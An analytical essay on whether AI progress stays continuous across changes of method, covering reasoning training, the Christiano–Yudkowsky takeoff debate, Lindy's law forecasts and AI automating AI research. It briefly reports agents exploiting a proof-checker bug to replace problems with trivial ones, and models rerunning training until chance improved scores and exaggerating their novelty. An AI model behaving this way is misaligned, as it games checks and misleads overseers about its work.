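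The analogy is weakest on physical limits. In 1975 Moore could compare the size of his components with the size of an atom and conclude that there was plenty of room left, but nobody can make a similar comparison for intelligence. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, treats the gap between today's methods and the best learner that could run on a chip as the main unknown. If the gap is large, AI could have more room to improve than silicon did, but researchers can't tell in advance how much of the gap a given method will close.

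Chipmakers also had many alternatives. Mollick counts at least 11 logic families, or ways of building circuits, in use during the 1970s, and a flaw in one did not hold back the others. AI companies have several options too, since they can improve their data, pretraining, RL and use of test-time compute, but these all work on the same model and depend on one another. RL achieves little on a weak base model, for example, whereas finer lines were useful on a chip of any size.

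## Whether a smooth series of methods is evidence for continuity

AI progress neither stalled nor jumped when reasoning models arrived, though it did speed up. Robust continuity would mean that progress would have stayed smooth even if reasoning training had come late or failed. A chart of capability scores can't establish that, because it covers only what happened.

Progress can look smooth whether or not its continuity is robust. Suppose the leading companies had six half-finished methods in 2024, any of which could have made up for the lost gains from pretraining. Without reasoning training, another method would have taken over. Now suppose reasoning training was their only method, and it happened to work. Without it, progress would have slowed or stopped. The chart looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how companies find and develop new methods.

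### The case for robust continuity

The case rests on four claims. The first two are reasons not to expect a long stall, and the other two are reasons not to expect a large jump.

1. When returns to a method fall, companies move money and researchers to alternatives.
2. Several alternatives are always partly developed.
3. A new method starts out weak, and developers scale it up gradually.
4. Many small improvements matter more than a few large ones.

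Labs certainly shifted spending to post-training, since it had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. But much of the research behind o1 probably predates the disappointment with Orion, because OpenAI released a preview of o1 two months before that disappointment was reported. The shift in spending explains how fast RL grew after 2024, but not why labs had a working method to spend the money on.

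Other companies matched o1 quickly, which is the best evidence that alternatives were close at hand. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), judged the two models similar in scale and results, and thought that R1 had probably cost very little to make once DeepSeek had a strong base model. He added that Anthropic and many other companies had found that the method worked. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, pointed out that the algorithms are only lines of code and don't need massive computing power in the early stages.

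Copying is easier than discovering, however. After o1 appeared in September 2024, every research team knew which of its many ideas deserved attention. The low cost also raises the question of why nobody had released such a model earlier. By March 2023, when it released GPT-4, OpenAI had a base model with about the same pretraining loss as o3's. If a million dollars of RL was enough for what Amodei calls "huge gains", the company could have afforded it then, but it took another 18 months to release o1. Perhaps researchers needed that time to make the training stable, or needed cheaper base models to experiment on. Either way, a valuable and fairly cheap method can take more than a year to appear, even in a field with billions of dollars to spend.

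The claim that new methods start out weak comes from Christiano's 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. Christiano accepted that a new competitor with a faster rate of progress could bring a giant gain if it was already far ahead when it entered the field, but he bet that it would enter when it was slightly worse than its predecessor. Suppose an old method scores 100 and doubles every year, while a new one scores 1 and grows tenfold every year. They meet after 2.9 years, at about 730, and from then on the best score grows tenfold a year. The trend gets steeper but doesn't jump. If nobody seriously tries the new method until a year after that point, it enters with five times the old method's score.

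Reasoning training did not have to catch up in this way, because it is an addition to a base model. A model given almost no RL is about as good as its base model, and each further dollar spent on RL improves it. Amodei describes companies working to raise their spending on RL from around a million dollars to hundreds of millions, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggested that RL might keep advancing in parallel with pretraining. The smooth arrival of reasoning models is therefore good evidence about additions to the current method, but weaker evidence about replacements, which have to start from the beginning.

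Small improvements may dominate in number but not in total effect. Participants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the time 15-fold with 21 innovations, which increased training speed by an average of about 14 per cent each. Amodei reports that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to having 1.2 times as much computing power, sometimes twice as much, and occasionally ten times as much. One tenfold improvement has the same effect as about 13 of the 1.2-fold ones.

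Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that large improvements had mattered far more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Combining improvements also reduced it by less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest, a factor of 7.9 instead of 21.7.

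They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 computing budgets. The switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network design, contributed about 352-fold and the Chinchilla rule another 3.7-fold, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for everything else in their list. These figures extrapolate a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. They also leave out better training data, where Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain, largely from gradual improvements. But the claim that many small improvements dominate looks wrong, at least for model design.

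Progress could still be smooth, because the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found an advantage of about eightfold at the weaker of two performance levels they tested and 29-fold at the stronger one, and they estimate about 77-fold for the budgets of 2017. Companies gained the benefit gradually as they built larger models. This supports Christiano's claim about weak beginnings but undermines the claim about small improvements. It also suggests that a similar method could have a much more abrupt effect if it arrived after companies had built large computers.

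### Where a new method starts

The most direct argument that a change of method would leave the trend intact is Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He is answering people who put off worrying about human-level AI because they think language models can't reach it. Alexander argues that even if they are right about language models, extrapolating the current trend may still give the best forecast.

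Alexander argues that while language models keep improving, companies don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals they already have. He expects one of these to work and progress to continue at the same rate from where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and a new method could use the large computers that companies already own.

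A few months of confusion would barely show in the record. At the pace since o1 of 13 ECI points a year, a four-month pause would set progress back about 4 points, less than o1 gained in a single release. OpenAI's experience with pretraining suggests that the confusion could last longer. The company's pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years, although it had plenty of money and was trying to revive a method it already understood. RL was bringing large gains in the meantime, which made the problem less urgent, so this isn't a clean test. But a company with no other way to improve its models might also find that its first few proposals fail at full scale.

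If Alexander is right that companies avoid alternatives for as long as language models improve, they will have tested those alternatives only at small scale by the time they need them. Small tests can badly understate how well a method works at large scale, as Davidson argues about pretraining methods. They can also overstate it, as they did for several of Khatri and colleagues' RL recipes. Companies would then have to spend large sums to find out which alternative is worth funding.

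The spare computing power is a good reason to expect any stall to be short, but not to expect progress to resume at the old rate. Reasoning models roughly doubled that rate. A method that made much better use of existing chips could push progress above the old trend as soon as a company ran it at full scale. Alexander's argument is stronger against the claim that AI would stall for decades than against the claim that it might jump.

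### The case for dependence

The opposing case is that continuity depended on a successor being ready, and that one success says little about whether the next will be. Suppose someone thinks robust continuity is as likely as not. If it is true, they expect a smooth record with 95 per cent probability. If it is false, they think a successor would still have arrived in time with 60 per cent probability. After seeing a smooth record, they should raise their confidence in robust continuity from 50 to 61 per cent:

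0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

Five independent changes of method, all smooth, would raise it to 91 per cent. Anyone counting them must list the methods before looking at the trend, and must include technologies that never had a successor.

Selection weakens the evidence further. People cite Moore's law as a series of S-curves because it kept going, and few people cite the airspeed record, which did not. If only smooth series attracted attention, finding one would be no evidence at all, because any series people noticed would be smooth whichever view was right. This is less of a problem for AI than for older technologies, because Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI progress would be continuous years before anyone knew how 2024 would turn out.

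Luck doesn't fully explain the timing either. RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, so reasoning training could not have worked well until pretraining had gone far enough. A method that depends on its predecessor's progress is more likely to arrive before the predecessor's gains run out. But this dependence only sets the earliest date the new method could work, and doesn't guarantee that researchers will find it soon afterwards.

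A method that arrives late can also cause a jump. If researchers had invented the transformer in 2023 instead of 2017, and companies had kept building larger LSTMs in the meantime, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that the switch would have been equivalent to having about 350 times as much computing power, instead of 77. They cite growth in training budgets of about fourfold a year, so more than four years of growth would have arrived as fast as engineers could adopt the new design. The real jump would probably have been smaller, because investors might not have paid for such large LSTMs.

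The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes this possibility much further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never reach human-level ability, but that a different, more brain-like kind of algorithm will. He thinks training it might take only a single gaming chip, and that getting from the first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. On this view, the smooth progress of language models is not evidence against a jump, because the methods measured so far don't include the one that would cause it.

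Byrnes considers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential, but gives a few examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to find. His main evidence is the human cortex, which shows that a general learning algorithm exists, though nobody has yet worked it out.

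The cortex shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that its first working version would improve abruptly. Byrnes's estimates of computing power and research time depend on his views about how the brain works, which he defends elsewhere. He acknowledges that his research estimate is unusual. Another objection is that AI systems might find the new method themselves, making its arrival part of a continuous acceleration in research. Byrnes disagrees and expects language models to help with research in the same way as earlier software.

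### If reasoning training had arrived in 2026

To see how much depended on timing, suppose that reasoning training had arrived in September 2026, two years late. The likelihood of such a delay depends on whether companies were searching independently. If five companies were, and each had a 30 per cent chance of success per year, the chance that all of them failed for two years would be 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If they all needed the same insight, and there was a 30 per cent chance per year of anyone having it, the chance of a two-year delay would be 0.7^2, or 49 per cent. DeepSeek and others followed OpenAI quickly, which suggests that the true figure was well below 49 per cent, but they had o1 as an example.

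Without reasoning models, progress might have continued at its earlier rate of about 6 ECI points a year. GPT-4.5 makes this plausible, because it scored 137, and at that rate the best score would have risen from about 132 in May 2024 to just under 137 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 looked like a failure beside o1, but without reasoning models it would have looked like normal, if very expensive, progress. At the same rate, the best score would have reached about 146 by September 2026.

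In a worse case, progress would have stalled as it did in the year after GPT-4, when the best score rose by only about 1.4 points. Starting from GPT-4.5, the best score would then have reached 139. The table compares the two cases with a continuation of the pace from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro. It assumes that the first year of reasoning training adds 20 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, to any other progress.

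| | Reasoning in 2024, pace since o1 continues | Late, after a mild slowdown | Late, after a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, September 2026 | 165 | 146 | 139 |
| Best score, September 2027 | 178 | 172 | 160 |
| Gain during that year | 13 | 26 | 21 |

After the mild slowdown, AI is about a year and a half behind in 2026 but catches up most of the way within a year. After the stall, it is two years behind and stays well behind. The catch-up might be slower if companies had to learn how to run RL at scale and collect suitable tasks, which took time in 2024. It might be faster because they would have far more chips. The catch-up would look most like a jump if a company kept its early versions private and its first public release had the whole 20 points. At the old rate, that model would be more than three years ahead of the trend. This is several times o1's surprise of eight months, but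 far below ten years, AI Impacts' lowest threshold for a discontinuity.

The effect on pretraining is harder to trace, because the success of reasoning models also changed how much companies were willing to invest. Soon after OpenAI announced o3, Vladimir Nesov, who analyses the computing power available for AI training, argued that this success made it more likely that pretraining would keep scaling, because impressive models help companies raise money for larger computers. He was answering people who had begun to say that reasoning models explained how progress could be fast even though pretraining had stalled.

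According to Nesov, companies were already on course to have training systems drawing about a gigawatt of power by the end of 2025, which could train models in 2026 with around 250 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. The next generation of systems would cost about $150 billion, which he had thought hard to justify without a stronger case. Given o3, he thought it plausible that companies would build them in 2026 and 2027 and use them to train models with 2,500 times GPT-4's computing power.

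Nesov also put the delay between a decision to build and the resulting AI progress at one to two years. The systems planned for 2025 would probably have gone ahead even without o1, so its success can explain little of the fall in OpenAI's loss that began in early 2026. A two-year delay in reasoning would have hurt pretraining later, by leaving companies without impressive products when they needed money for the $150 billion systems. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, 250 times GPT-4's computing power reduces the removable loss to 76 per cent of GPT-4's, and 2,500 times reduces it to 68 per cent. Without the increase from 250 to 2,500 times, the delayed reasoning training would start from a weaker base model.

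On the other hand, without a cheaper way to improve its models, OpenAI would have had more reason to put its chips and best researchers into fixing its large pretraining runs, and it might have recovered in 2025 instead of 2026. Investors might also have tolerated a pause if they could see that larger computers were on the way.

The mild slowdown seems more likely, because Anthropic's pretraining loss was still falling, GPT-4.5 was on the old trend, and larger computers were already under construction. The rate of progress depended heavily on when reasoning training arrived, but progress probably would not have stalled completely if it had arrived later. This is limited support for robust continuity, because the old method had not reached its limit. If it had, the larger computers would have helped much less and the second case would be the better guide.

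### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected

Christiano's view fits the arrival of reasoning models well. He had told Yudkowsky that leading projects had already made the easy improvements, so large gains would be hard to find. He expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of the steps depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release. Capability scores show modest steps and a steeper slope, as he had expected when a faster-growing method overtakes a slower one. The method also came from one of the best-funded companies in the field, and its rivals soon caught up.

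Yudkowsky had made few predictions about this stage, and his more confident claims concerned what happens once AI becomes far more powerful. Asked about Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap within two. He also said that a decisive technology might not bring a big jump on existing tasks at first, but scale much faster on tasks that were not yet popular. Reasoning models fit this description a little, since they gained far more in competition mathematics than on short factual questions.

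The episode also gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about investment. He argued that a large field can leave valuable ideas untried because its investment is not "dense enough to guarantee overlap". The 18 months between GPT-4 and o1 might be an example, if RL was as cheap as Amodei describes. But when the method arrived, it improved many times over several releases and did not give its inventor a lasting lead.

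The episode therefore favours Christiano slightly. If his view made a result like this 90 per cent likely and Yudkowsky's made it 70 per cent likely, the evidence favours Christiano by a factor of about 1.3. These numbers are illustrative, but the factor can't be much larger, because Yudkowsky's view allowed for ordinary progress until shortly before the end.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's one formal bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, instead favors Yudkowsky. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's announcement that the result came from an experimental reasoning model, not a task-specific method. The change of method thus helped Yudkowsky win the bet, even though it arrived much as Christiano expected new methods would.

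Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. But he wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in proving theorems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth, which they failed, was much harder. With a different set of problems, the same models could have missed the gold medal, and Christiano would have won.

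A method that replaced pretrained language models would be a better test of the two views. Christiano's view implies that early versions would be worse than the leading models, or only slightly better, and that several companies would be improving them before they mattered much. On Yudkowsky's view, a little-known prototype could pass the leading models before most companies had begun to invest in it.

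## How soon another method could arrive

AI progress will continue without a pause only if researchers find a new method before the present ones stop producing gains. Nobody knows when either will happen. Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new method with a rule for forecasting things one doesn't understand. The supply of chips, text and training tasks gives some idea of how long the present methods will last. AI systems might shorten the wait for a new method by doing part of the research.

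### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law, which holds that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with geysers. A geyser that last erupted 10 minutes ago will probably erupt in the next hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to, because you would have to have arrived by chance at the very end of a 100,000-year wait.

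If something has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

a / (a + t)

The formula assumes that we are equally likely to have come across the process at any point in its life. If a fraction u of that life is over, the whole life is a/u years, and more than t years remain if u is less than a/(a + t). Since u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability that more than t years remain is also a/(a + t). The geyser that erupted 10 minutes ago has a 60/70, or 86 per cent, chance of erupting within the hour, and the other's chance is about one in 900 million.

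A process that has lasted *a* years has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another *a* years and a 25 per cent chance of ending within *a*/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, so *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance on that scale within about five years. He also applies the law to the scaling trend itself. If the era of scaling began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

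These estimates don't show that a successor will arrive on time. If scaling stopped tomorrow, the law would imply an even chance of waiting more than nine years for another advance as large as the transformer, but Alexander expects only a few months of confusion. He expects a shorter wait because he believes companies already have promising proposals to try. The formula uses only elapsed time, so it can't account for such proposals.

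### Which date to count from

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary starting date for scaling. Counting from 2010 instead would lower the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22 to 11 per cent. He also describes the law as a way to forecast when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster in 2024, and counting from then gives a 50 per cent chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further speed-up, so even a correct forecast would not show whether progress was about to stall.

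The answer also depends on how large an advance one is waiting for. Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to today's language models, and the formula gives a different wait for each of the last four:

| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25 per cent chance of another within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
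| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Reasoning and test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

Suppose that the end of scaling and the arrival of a successor are independent and both follow Lindy's law. If scaling has lasted seven years, it has a 54 per cent chance of ending before another transformer-sized advance arrives. For an advance the size of reasoning training, the chance is 30 per cent. But companies would search harder for a successor once scaling slowed, so the two events are not really independent and both figures are probably too high.

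The list follows the ancestry of today's models, so it leaves out designs that the transformer replaced, such as the LSTM. Its gaps shrink from 43 years, between an early neural network of 1967 and modern deep learning, to two years at the end. Advances could be coming faster, or Alexander could remember recent ones more easily than equally modest ones from the 1980s. Large advances are also hard to recognise when they are new. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and few people would have added it to such a list. The transformer's successor may likewise already exist in a paper that few people have read.

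Lindy's law also does not account for the number of people searching. Suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and keeps doubling at that rate, and the law applies to total effort instead of years. The chance of another transformer-sized advance would then reach 25 per cent in 13 months and 50 per cent in less than three years. But each advance may take more effort than the last, as it did in chipmaking. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he treats the law's estimates as an upper bound on the wait. They are an upper bound only if the difficulty of finding new ideas has not grown faster than the field.

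### How long the present methods can last

Computing power is easier to project than the other inputs to current methods. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5-fold growth in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending on hardware, and threefold growth in the efficiency of algorithms. The result is that "effective compute" grows about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. They think this could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, which would mean a thousandfold increase, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

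Growth in spending is the least likely of the three trends to last. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, about three-fifths of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms.

For now, revenue is growing fast enough to support more spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even without any one company speeding up. Revenue growth will slow if Anthropic can't keep growing tenfold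 a year now that it is large.

AI companies are shorter of training text than of money. Models can write more text, but Genewein and colleagues warn that repeatedly training models on their own unimproved output makes them stagnate or get worse. A more promising method is to let a model spend a lot of test-time compute on each answer, keep the improved answers, and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in a similar way, by searching for good moves and then learning to find them with less search. Where this works, companies can overcome a shortage of text by buying more computing power.

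Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) describes a large market for such tasks, with some suppliers earning more than $100 million or even $1 billion. He and many researchers he knows find the average quality remarkably low, but the leading companies still benefit from the tasks they buy. Many of the flaws can be fixed, so better tasks could bring further gains without a new method.

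But stronger models need stricter checking. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. In RL, a bug like this would reward models for cheating instead of doing mathematics. Usable tasks could therefore run short even while the number for sale keeps growing.

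RL also can't keep increasing its share of the computing budget. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training stages have begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that in 2026 or 2027 this limit would slow the growth of time horizons from its pace of tenfold a year. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR still estimated growth at about tenfold a year.

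OpenAI's loss figures give another estimate of how long the present methods will last. According to overfeed.news, the company expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pretraining would reduce the loss from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain found, or in 14 to 19 months at the average pace since 2022. Neither estimate requires a new method, but the faster one assumes that the improvements behind the 2026 models are not used up.

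If the present methods last another three years, Lindy's law gives a 60 per cent chance that an advance the size of reasoning training arrives in that time, but only a 25 per cent chance of one the size of the transformer. There is therefore a serious risk that the next method will arrive late if it has to replace the transformer, and less risk if it only has to add to it.

### Whether AI systems can find the next method

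The next method could arrive sooner than all these estimates if AI systems invent it themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a small-scale test of this by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training technique without internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before.

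Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, or 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for how much it slowed training, and even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work. Two newer models failed to match SDPO's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so both coming up with an idea and implementing it were difficult.

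SDPO is a modest improvement to an existing stage of training, and a system that can't match it seems unlikely to invent a replacement for the transformer. But the test is harsh, because researchers publish the ideas that work, and most attempts by human teams fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count how many matched SDPO. The experiment also covers only one technique, and AI companies rarely leave a model to do research alone.

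METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing people and AI systems working together. They concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

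How much of this speed-up AI caused is disputed, and outsiders cannot settle the question because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. The result still surprised some informed forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so if those grow no faster, better methods have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery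 grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, although people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic's researchers may choose the ideas and use AI to test them much faster, whereas Epoch AI's models had to find the ideas too. Lambert expects this division of labour to continue. He thinks that within two to three years AI could automate pretraining research, at least choosing the architecture and data for the present kind of model, but that this will not make models "dramatically different in nature". Faster testing should still shorten the wait for a new method. A person with an unusual idea could find out in days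 whether it works, and companies could test many alternatives before they needed one.

Pachocki is more optimistic about pretraining itself. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that another burst of advances could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. He knows about research that outsiders can't see, but his wording commits him to little. If gw is right that OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 came mostly from unused improvements, a second burst would need new discoveries. It would also extend the life of pretraining without showing that anyone could find a method to replace it.

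### Disagreement about a successor

Charlie O'Neill is not sure that language models trained with RL can find another innovation as large as RL. If progress now needs one and they can't find it, progress might level off. He made this argument in a September 2026 interview with Patel, where he also compared AI with Moore's law, much as the S-curve argument does. This account of his argument about RL comes from 张's Chinese article on the interview, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

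O'Neill's reason is that RL needs a goal specified in advance. AI systems can lower a loss or raise a test score, but a new paradigm often begins when someone chooses a different goal. DeepMind once hoped to reach general intelligence through games, whereas Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next token of ordinary text. O'Neill attributes Radford's choice to human intuition, because no existing measure of progress would have led to it.

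Genewein and colleagues discuss a related possibility they call the abstraction barrier. They doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could develop general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. AI has since produced major mathematical proofs, but they class such results as exploration within a framework people had already built. The proofs show that AI can make important discoveries when a computer can check the answer, but they provide less evidence about whether it could decide, as Radford did, that a different problem was worth solving.

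John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, recalls that people at OpenAI also doubted Radford's kind of training at first. They expected the important parts of language to make up so little of the prediction error that a model would never learn them. He thinks the most important advances often came from kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect. This supports O'Neill's claim that optimising a known measure is not enough. But if researchers find new paradigms largely by trying things that might not work, AI systems without good intuition could still help by reducing the resources each trial takes.

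Schulman attributes a possible delay to models' poor judgement rather than to a missing paradigm. Each new model amazes people, then begins to seem dumb after a month or so, and he thinks this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggests that AI could master every benchmark and still struggle with the real world, though he considers this unlikely. He would also be surprised if progress levelled off just before AI overtook human researchers, and he thinks strict regulation is more likely to cause a delay than any technical limit.

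The next step is easier to forecast if it adds to present methods than if it replaces them. Genewein and colleagues expect additions such as long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training, which many researchers are already working on with leading models. They consider it "near impossible" to predict a true paradigm shift or its effects. We can't tell from data on today's models how much computing power a replacement would need or how quickly it would improve. O'Neill similarly distinguishes between another addition like RL and having to abandon neural networks altogether.

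None of the three researchers in Patel's interview expects a long stall. O'Neill raised his concern because Patel had asked for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. When Patel asked how long it would take AI to surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work, Schulman said three to four years, Millidge about five, and O'Neill five to ten.
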